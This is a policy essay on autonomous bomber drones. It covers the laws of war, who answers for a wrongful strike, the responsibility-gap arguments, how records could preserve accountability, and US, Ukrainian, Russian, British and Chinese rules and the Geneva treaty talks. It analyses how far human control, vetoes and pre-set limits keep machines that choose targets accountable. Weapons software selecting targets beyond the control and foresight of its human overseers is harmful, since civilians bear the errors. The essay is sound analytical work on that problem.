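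The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC lists systems that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects. Most modern image recognition uses machine learning, so a broad reading could prohibit almost any bomber that finds targets by camera. But software that keeps learning after launch differs from software that its developers have trained, frozen and tested. Even if nobody can explain why frozen software scored one truck above another, thousands of tests could show how often it errs in particular conditions. A commander who uses it only in those conditions can predict its performance reasonably well, but the ICRC's comparison with "blind firing" is fair when it is used in untested conditions.

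### Whether autonomy spares civilians

The United States argues that existing law already provides a comprehensive framework, and it rejects "human control" as a legal standard. At talks in March 2026, its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The article also reports the US argument that fixed standards would disadvantage armed forces against enemies who are not bound by them. That is a real military concern, but it would apply equally to the rules the United States already accepts.

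The more serious argument is that autonomy can save civilians. The United States, in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it for seven years with hundreds of sorties and bombs before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons need fewer attempts and can carry smaller warheads. The paper also mentions software that finds civilians in surveillance video and ammunition that destroys itself if it misses.

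These benefits are real, but in most of the examples a person chooses the target or a machine shoots down incoming rockets. Laser-guided bombs are a particularly weak precedent, because the Congressional Research Service lists them among the manually guided munitions that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover. The evidence therefore supports terminal guidance much better than it supports letting a bomber choose what to attack. The closest example is the CBU-105, a weapon whose submunitions detect and attack armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided over an area. It shows that automatic target selection can be better than no selection, at least against armour.

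According to the 2019 paper, an autonomous weapon that attacks enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, and the law might even require using it as a precaution. Article 57 supports this because it requires the attacker to choose the means that minimise civilian harm. But it also favours a bomber with an operator if one is available and would cause less harm.

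### Whether machines can meet the duties

Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell fighters from civilians, because they can't interpret subtle cues, and would lack the judgment to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The objection about judgment is harder to answer with better technology. A sensor might one day recognise a surrender more reliably than a tired pilot, but no sensor can determine how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

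Defenders of autonomy can reply that the commander makes this judgment before launch and the software only carries it out. Some legal scholars go further and argue that Article 57 doesn't require human judgment at the moment of targeting. The reply holds for the column on the plain, where the commander has little to weigh and little is likely to change, but not for the truck in the town, because the facts she would need don't exist yet when she launches the bomber.

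Human Rights Watch's proposals allow for this distinction. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control, and regulate the others. It also says more broadly that machine selection is incompatible with the law, which goes beyond both its proposals and what the example of the column supports.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) concedes that soldiers and police officers also violate people's rights, "sometimes egregiously", as the drone operators in Kherson did. It argues that people, unlike machines, can also respect those rights and understand the consequences of violating them. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for attacks, but it doesn't show that a particular autonomous weapon would kill more civilians than a particular army's pilots would.

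Human Rights Watch also relies on the Martens clause, Article 1(2) of the protocol, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. As evidence of public conscience, it cites demands for a ban from thousands of scientists and AI experts, more than 24 Nobel Peace laureates and more than 160 religious leaders and organisations. These demands show serious opposition, but they are not a survey of the public. The United States could also answer that existing treaties already cover attacks with autonomous weapons, leaving the clause little to add. That answer is weaker on dignity, because the rules on distinction and proportionality don't address whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to select a person to kill, even a lawful target.

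## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose a bomber drone bombs a lorry carrying flour and kills the driver and two passengers. The army had meant to hit an ammunition lorry of the same make, and nobody intended to kill civilians. The driver's widow asks who is responsible. The answer depends on how the army was using the drone and on whether she wants a criminal conviction, compensation or an explanation.

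### Crimes, commanders, states and lawsuits

A crime combines a prohibited act with a guilty state of mind. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains that a war crime requires a "willful" act, one that the accused committed intentionally or, for some violations, recklessly. An operator who honestly mistook the flour lorry for the ammunition lorry did neither, even if a more careful operator would have noticed the difference. The drone operators in Kherson, by contrast, could see that they were attacking civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is narrower than Crootof, limiting direct guilt for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack to people who deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. The difference matters for a commander who knowingly launches an unreliable drone, because she may be reckless without intending harm.

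Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for a subordinate's crime if she had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine doesn't apply if the operator made an honest mistake, because the operator then committed no crime.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to a machine. Human Rights Watch points out that a machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime, and that nobody can punish it. The commander may also not know what the machine is about to attack, or be unable to stop it. Her duty to investigate begins when she receives information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put her on notice about every robot of the same model. It should for bombers that run identical software,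 since they all share the fault.

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The legal website Rethinking SLIC notes that the law of state responsibility doesn't require the state of mind that criminal law does, and Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to blame the state that used the weapon. But the state must have done something unlawful, such as failing to take feasible precautions to verify that the lorry was a military target. If the army took those precautions and still made a reasonable mistake, the strike may have been lawful. Crootof (2022) writes in *War Torts* that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. International law also gives the widow no individual remedy, because reparations normally pass between states.

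A victim of a wrongful strike could sue for damages in a national court. Human Rights Watch examined American law, which is generally friendly to lawsuits, and found that immunity rules out almost all such suits. The US military is immune from claims about policy decisions (probably including its choice of weapons), wartime combat and acts in foreign countries. Human Rights Watch also found manufacturers immune if they followed government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military, and immune from claims about acts in wartime.

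The wartime immunity of contractors has since narrowed. In 2016 a suicide bomber who worked for Fluor, a military contractor, wounded Winston Tyler Hencely, a former soldier, on an American base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued Fluor for supervising the bomber negligently, and in April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the case could continue. In an August 2026 note on the ruling, the Congressional Research Service explains that the combat exception now blocks such claims only if the contractor's conduct can count as the government's own. The dissenting judges feared that lawsuits would expose combat decisions and sensitive documents to the courts. Congress could restore the wider immunity by passing a law.

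A drone maker would lose less protection from the end of the old rule than it might fear. The Court left standing *Boyle*, a 1988 decision that protects a contractor when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue. *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield*, a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that *Boyle* concerned a procurement contract. A company selling drones to an army is in much the same position. If the army specified how readily the software should flag lorries, the maker is probably still protected, but it may not be if the version it delivered departed from that specification.

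Even then, the widow would have to prove a defect. If the contract allows the software to flag 2% of civilian vehicles by mistake, flagging one flour lorry doesn't show that it malfunctioned. The army is better placed to sue. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, says in an article by the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product.

### The lorry under the four arrangements

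| Arrangement | Who decided | What they knew | Evidence if the bomber returns | Evidence if it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every bomb | The operator chose the lorry and released the bomb | The briefing and live video | The full video | Any video the operator's station saved |
| Software finishes the attack | The pilot marked a lorry, and the software aimed and released | The briefing and a view from perhaps two kilometres away | Pictures from marking and release | The picture from marking, if the station saved it |
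| One person supervises several bombers, with a veto | The commander approved a target profile, the software chose the lorry, and the supervisor did not stop it | The commander had test results, and the supervisor may have seen only a label | The video and the supervisor's screen log | The screen log |
| Limits set before launch | The commander set the limits, and the software chose the lorry | Maps, scouting reports and test results | The video and the commander's order | The order and whatever she had read |

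When an operator approves every bomb, investigators can watch the video he watched and question him. If it plainly shows sacks of flour on the lorry he bombed, and he saw them, he may be guilty of a war crime. If he was careless, the army can discipline him. His commander also bears some responsibility if she told the crew to bomb "any lorry on this road" or ignored their earlier mistakes.

A drone with terminal guidance can hit a flour lorry instead of an ammunition lorry in two ways. The pilot may have marked the flour lorry by mistake, in which case the error is his. Or he may have marked the ammunition lorry, and the software may have switched to the flour lorry when the two passed each other behind a barn. In that case nobody chose the flour lorry, and investigators should turn to the people who tested the software and allowed its use in traffic. In principle, the manufacturer could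 be liable too. Without images from when the target was marked and the weapon released, the pilot will probably get the blame either way.

A supervisor with a veto is even easier to blame, because his name is attached to the strike. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame for an organisation's failures because he is nearest the system. It also cites research that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor with 15 seconds and a small picture lacks the relevant facts, so the officer who gave him that many aircraft has more to answer for than he does.

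When a drone operates under limits set before launch, the commander is the obvious person to hold responsible. She never saw the lorry, but she could have found out how often the software mistakes civilian lorries for targets and how many of them use the road. If her staff told her that two in three vehicles flagged on that road would be civilian, as on the busy road in the earlier example, the strike was a likely result of her order, and a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. If they told her the figure was one in a thousand, it would be hard to call her even careless.

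The state's responsibility hardly depends on whether a person or the drone chose the target. The state sent the drone, and it owes reparations if the strike was unlawful.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that nobody could justly be blamed for the deaths some future weapons cause. His premise is that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that armies owe this even to their enemies, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but considers a weapon unethical to use if it typically leaves no one responsible.

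He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow then considers who could be responsible:

- The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets. Nor are they if it has learned to act in ways they couldn't predict, just as parents aren't to blame for what their grown children do.
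- The commanding officer took a risk, as an officer does who fires artillery. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, punishing her for its choice is unfair.
- The machine can't be responsible, because responsibility implies that someone could punish it, and punishment requires an ability to suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear responsibility themselves. He argues that using these weapons in war is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

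The argument is persuasive for the machine Sparrow describes, but the one that hit the flour lorry was quite different. Sparrow's aircraft acts on something like its own beliefs and values, which it can revise. A bomber with fixed recognition software compares shapes with a target profile and sometimes misidentifies them. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, which would leave the commander in the same position as the artillery officer. But he also distinguishes autonomous weapons by their ability to choose targets, so a drone that hunts for lorries is a borderline case. Wood and colleagues warn more generally that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another.

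Sparrow thinks that human approval avoids the problem for now, but he expects jamming and the speed of combat to push armies into giving it up. He also notes that approval may hide a version of the same problem. A pilot who attacks because software has put an "enemy" icon on his screen is relying on a judgment that somebody or something else made.

Human Rights Watch's legal version of the argument applies to any attack that no person intended or foresaw, even if the machine has no values of its own. The flour lorry case fits that description well. In such a case, nobody is guilty under criminal law, immunities block civil claims, and the programmer and the operator can each blame the other. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban these weapons.

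Much of this would also be true without autonomy, because an operator who honestly mistook the lorry for a military target would escape conviction too. But a court can examine what an operator knew when he chose the lorry, and sometimes he knew it was civilian. If software made the choice, the court can examine only people's earlier, more general decisions.

### Whoever activates the weapon answers for it

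The simplest reply is that those earlier decisions are enough to assign responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses Roorda's argument that there is no responsibility gap if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. In Roorda's view, commanders who follow the procedure will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, they are responsible because that decision was culpable. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

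Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would respect such restrictions. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. This is a good reason to expect more civilian deaths, but not to think that nobody would be responsible for them. A commander who sends a drone into a town after it was tested in open country is easier to blame than one who stays within the limits.

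The reply is weaker when a commander follows the procedure without understanding the weapon. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, published an officer's description of such a case. An allied force's AI recommends a target with a stated confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, thirty of which go to the legal adviser. The commander must answer for a recommendation that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. It is easy to identify the commander as legally responsible, but doing so does little good if they couldn't have known that the recommendation was wrong.

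### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to explain what would make the commander's responsibility real by setting two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the weapon responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts behind those reasons. One can test this by changing a fact and asking whether the weapon would behave differently. The army wanted to destroy the lorry because of the ammunition. If the drone would attack any lorry of that make, whatever its load, it isn't tracking the army's reason. A record of correct answers doesn't prove that a weapon is tracking the right reasons. The paper describes software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently very well, by checking for snow in the background.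 It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software trained to recognise army lorries from pictures taken in depots might likewise have learned to recognise the depots instead of the lorries.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who can't properly control the car when it crashes but is responsible because she chose to drink before driving. A commander who can't call a drone back after launch is responsible in the same way, provided she understood what she was launching.

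This explains how well-meaning people can create a gap. The programmers know that the software confuses two makes of lorry, but they assume that the commander will allow for it. The commander knows that she will have to answer for the strike, but she thinks the software is better than it is. Nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility, so nobody meets the condition. Giving the commander the error rates for that road before she signs the order would help to close the gap, and would probably do more for accountability than adding a supervisor with 15 seconds per target.

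Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and on this point Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Asaro and other campaigners. But in 2018 they still thought that an autonomous weapon attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition, and they doubted that commanders had the training to meet the tracing condition. The conditions also don't guarantee decent behaviour. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and guilty, and by that measure the operators in Kherson had meaningful control.

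People can disagree about whose reasons a weapon should track. Longo objects that tying responsibility to control assumes people always act deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation, which few can do in a war. That objection is fair for an operator under fire, but less so for a commander who had a day to plan the mission.

### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations of the law of war without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, and she thinks nobody should face criminal punishment in such cases. Modern tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, developed after the Industrial Revolution produced machines that injured people without anyone intending it. *War Torts* proposes an equivalent for war, in which the state pays for serious violations by its weapons. The widow would not have to prove that any officer was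 at fault. Crootof's 2022 article extends the proposal to lawful but unintended harm, so the state would also pay if its mistake about the lorry was reasonable.

This would give armies a financial reason to improve their drones. If the state pays $300,000 for the three deaths and one release in a hundred goes wrong like this, the expected cost is $3,000 per release, more than four times the roughly $670 per sortie that the army loses in aircraft. Halving the error rate would save $15 million over 10,000 releases, which would pay for a great deal of testing.

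Human Rights Watch replies that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it doesn't punish or condemn anyone. A rich state might treat payments for dead lorry drivers as a running cost. The objection would be decisive if Crootof wanted to replace criminal law, but she proposes a "complementary" system, under which a reckless commander could still go to prison. The more practical difficulty is that states would have to agree to pay. The widow would also have to show whose drone it was, which may be hard where both sides fly similar aircraft and neither publishes its records.

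### Records that survive the mission

Longo reports a distinction between four responsibility gaps: nobody deserves blame, nobody can explain the decision, the public gets no explanation, or nobody is both able and motivated to prevent the harm. Records can help with the last three. They can't identify a guilty person when nobody is guilty, but they can stop someone who is guilty from blaming the machine.

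| Record | What it could settle about the lorry | If the drone is cheap | If the drone is silent | If the drone is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authorisation | Who activated the attack | Costs a few seconds of an officer's time | Works, because it happens on the ground | Survives |
| Recorded limits | Whether the lorry was inside the permitted area, time and profile | Costs almost nothing | Works, but the drone's actual position is unknown until it returns | Survives, without the position |
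| Stored images | What the operator or the software had in view | Adds a little to the price | Stay on board until the drone returns | Usually lost |
| Protected flight log | Which software version flew, what it detected and when the link failed | May cost too much for a $400 drone and take up weight | Stays on board until the drone returns | Survives only if someone finds it |

The cheapest records are also the most durable, because they stay on the ground. An army may be right that it can't afford a protected recorder on a $400 one-way drone, but it can afford to keep a signed order with a map, a time window, the software version and the error rates that the commander had read.

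Even a short authorisation procedure takes time. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. If this exchange takes 10 seconds, it uses a ninth of a 90-second window but two-thirds of the 15 seconds an overloaded supervisor has. The Cove also proposes a second authority for riskier strikes and a review afterwards that records the model and its confidence.

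If a bomber has a 3.3% chance of being lost on each flight, its recordings survive about 97% of flights. Wrongful strikes may be more common on the flights whose recordings are lost, because the jamming that brings an aircraft down can also leave its software without human supervision. Sending a single picture by radio just before the weapon is released would preserve the most important evidence, but the transmission could reveal a drone that is keeping radio silence to avoid detection.

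A recorder that survives a crash can also fall into enemy hands. Encryption would protect the army's secrets, but it could also stop investigators from reading the data. Ukrainian officials could read what the drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for only because its makers had left the module unencrypted. An army could give the key to a military prosecutor or an inspector outside the unit, which would at least keep the people under investigation from controlling the evidence.

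What the log contains matters as much as whether it survives. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, quotes the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, as recommending audit trails for automated weapons. A log of forty entries that each read "approved" would technically meet this recommendation without explaining any of the decisions. Longo wants logs to include the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, so that reviewers can distinguish between operator overload, rule-breaking and reasonable disagreement. Without those reasons, Longo warns, such procedures may show control only on paper. The Cipher Brief would also document what commanders asked the system to optimise, arguing that accountability cannot rest on an operator's last click under fire.

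The remaining case is the drone that transmits nothing in flight, hits the lorry and never returns. If missing evidence always helps the army, the army has little reason to preserve any. A compensation scheme like Crootof's could reverse this with a presumption that the drone was responsible whenever a state admits it had one in the area but can't produce the drone's order and limits. Some states would then pay for strikes they didn't carry out, but they could avoid most of those payments by keeping these records on the ground.

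## National rules and the treaty talks

An army is more likely to keep signed orders and flight logs if its government or a treaty requires it to. Governments can also specify which decisions about an attack people must make themselves. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but they deal mainly with which officials must approve a weapon and leave commanders considerable freedom in how to use it.

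### Two reviews and a waiver

The American rule, Directive 3000.09, requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it adds two senior reviews for most weapons that can select targets by themselves. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often describe it that way.

According to the Congressional Research Service, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group that includes Pentagon lawyers and the director of operational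 testing advises them. The ordinary tests and weapons reviews still apply.

Any bomber that can select targets by itself needs the senior reviews, even if it would do so only after losing contact. The reviews aren't required for one that can attack only targets a person has picked.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases, defend vehicles with people aboard, or defend drones and robotic vehicles already in the field. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. An interceptor guarding an air base would probably qualify for the exemption, but a bomber hunting trucks 15 kilometres away would not. The bomber's owner might still argue that bombing an anti-aircraft gun defends the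 other drones nearby.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive one or both of the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out. An official who believes that delay leads to soldiers' deaths could find such a need often.

Congress has responded by requiring reports. The Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. Until the end of 2029, the Secretary must also send them a yearly report on autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. A law for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to report waivers. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Pentagon has 30 days to report each waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, and the report may include a classified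 annex. A bomber could therefore fly missions for up to 30 days before Congress learned that nobody had reviewed it.

The Pentagon has said little publicly about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan interprets the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. This inference is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it.

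The Pentagon also has softer guidelines, and the evidence about them is mixed. In 2021 it issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, according to KJZZ. The division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, while the Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects under way. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

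### The update due on 3 September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to Adevărul, officials were still reviewing the directive in late September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

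The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without telling the public. The defence committees should know about any update, because the 30-day rule applies to any change, but they don't have to share the notice. If there is an update, nobody outside the government can say what it changed.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the President wants. It calls for faster adoption of AI, the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A bomber whose supervisor has a working link and a veto could meet that definition, but one that transmits nothing after launch would have trouble doing so unless the Pentagon accepts reviewing recordings after a flight and correcting the software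 before the next one as sufficient control.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter of 12 June he asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent weaker safeguards from causing friendly fire or killing civilians in countries that host American bases. He warned that those countries might then restrict access to the bases, which gave enemies a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into attacking the wrong people. The risk to bases is a good argument that safeguards can also help the mission, because one wrongful strike could leave the military without an airfield it needs.

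Others want the update to change what counts as a weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still think mainly about the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that commands many drones at once. If such software picks ten trucks and sends each location to a different bomber, each bomber only flies to a place and drops its bomb. A reviewer who examined the aircraft alone might find nothing autonomous about it, even though no person chose the trucks. Bondar and Mande would apply the directive to any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive's existing test arguably covers this case, since no operator selected the targets, but saying so explicitly would prevent a dispute later.

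Congress is also considering rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved detailed provisions, while the House version of the bill would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but leave it more discretion. It was uncertain whether the Senate version would become law.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

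In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a version of the American armed forces' official doctrine for deciding what to attack, which Bloomberg obtained and described in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes today's practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

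For bombers, the first passage most naturally describes one person supervising several aircraft with a veto, and the second describes limits set before launch. But "actions" is broad enough to include software moving a camera to a suspicious vehicle, which few people would object to.

The chapter predicts what the armed forces may need but doesn't approve any particular weapon. An autonomous bomber would still have to pass the reviews in the directive or receive a waiver. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and that one of the main changes was more material on protecting civilians.

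Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Both statements may be true of current practice, but they are compatible with a doctrine about the future and don't commit the department to anything. The first also depends on which decisions count as critical. If the critical decision is approving a target profile, a bomber could then choose each target on its own, and the official could still say that a human had been in the loop.

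This difference between practice and binding rules was also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks but held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept any lawful use of their models. The two sides fell out in February, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. A US appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that accompanied C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Anthropic asked for more than the directive requires, but roughly what the Pentagon says it already does. The Pentagon argues that elected officials and commanders should decide how the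 armed forces use lawful tools, and the June memorandum accordingly forbids arrangements that let a company disable a system soldiers depend on. The counterargument is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy alone but needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous and robotic weapons across the American armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the military has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019.

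The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet, but officials plan to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. She writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* partly disagrees, arguing that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. However, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under the planning memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary would delegate whatever powers he has.

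A new headquarters doesn't change the directive, so a bomber that picks its own targets would need the same approvals as before. But the command would influence which drones the services buy, how quickly they test them and how soon units receive them. It would also have a strong institutional interest in autonomy succeeding. According to CSIS, the group it may grow from had a budget of $225 million in late 2025, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, 240 times as much. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational tests, which could help fix faults faster but would put the organisation that wants the weapon in charge of judging it. Gallego had asked whether the existing group employed anyone to work on preventing civilian harm. That question would be worth asking again before the Senate confirms a commander.

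### Ukraine, Russia, Britain and China

Ukraine doesn't appear to have published anything like the American directive. Its officials have said that humans make the final decision to attack. Taken literally, this allows human approval and terminal guidance but rules out both arrangements in which software picks the target.

Most Ukrainian practice seems to match the officials' statement. According to Bondar and Mande, a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Tan reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, although the drones could keep adjusting their flight after losing the signal. The exceptions are the reported tests in Crimea and the unconfirmed "Terminator" flight near Chasiv Yar. Ukraine may not keep to the statement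 for long because its government is fighting for survival.

Russia told the UN talks in working papers from 2022 and 2023 that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how people control autonomous weapons. It lists limits on targets, time and area as possible methods of control. This position would not ban any of the four arrangements in advance, but the law of war would still apply to each attack.

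In practice, Russia seems to have gone further than Ukraine in using autonomous drones. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a one-way drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but they later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" means that the drone also plans its own mission. If software chose the target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, that drone was an autonomous weapon by the American definition, even though people had planned most of the attack.

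*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or operating limits that people set beforehand. The policy could therefore allow all four arrangements, although it rejects weapons without meaningful human involvement across their whole life, from design to use. A British commander could send an unsupervised bomber against an armoured column on an empty plain if the limits were tight enough, but the same mission over a town would be very hard to reconcile with the policy.

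China proposed a narrower ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks. The paper describes these weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without any human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time.

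A silent bomber with fixed software falls between these two descriptions. It isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it after launch. But it lacks at least one feature of an unacceptable weapon, because its software doesn't learn during the flight, and it may also be reasonably discriminating in an empty area. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it forbids hardly any bomber that an army would want to buy. China could therefore support a prohibition and still develop most of what its rivals are developing. There is little public evidence of how China or Britain would use autonomous bombers in combat, so their stated rules are harder to compare with practice than those of the two countries at war.

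The table applies each rule or position to the four arrangements. Only the American directive is a binding internal rule with a procedure attached. The rest are doctrine, policy, official statements or proposals.

| Rule or position | A person approves every bomb | Software finishes the attack | One person supervises, with a veto | Limits set before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after senior review or with a waiver | Allowed after senior review or with a waiver |
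| US targeting doctrine, 2026 | Treated as current practice | Compatible with current practice | Expected in future | Possibly necessary in future |
| Ukrainian officials' statements | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if software picks the target | Forbidden |
| Russian papers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| British policy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed where supervision suits the context | Allowed where the limits give people enough control |
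| Chinese proposal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people can stop it at any time | Unclear without a link, and forbidden if the weapon has all five features |
| UN experts' draft, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted, and forbidden against people | Restricted, and forbidden against people |

No government in the table objects to terminal guidance. Opponents of autonomous weapons mostly accept it too, provided a person really chose the target. The disagreement is over letting software make that choice, and it is sharpest for drones that nobody can call back.

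### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its meetings decide by consensus, so a few governments can block agreement. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017 and worked on a draft text up to September 2026.

Two disputes over that text matter especially for bombers. The first is about what role people must play. The 2025 draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context, while the United States prefers "good faith human judgement and care". A commander can exercise judgement and care before launch and then leave the drone to operate on its own. "Control" suggests that she should still be able to affect what it does, although the draft also accepted preset limits as one means of control. The American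 wording would therefore make it easier to justify a bomber without a communications link.

The second dispute is over the rule the ICRC wants restored, which would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Without it, a bomber could also search for delivery trucks that soldiers might be using, subject only to the general law and the commander's own limits.

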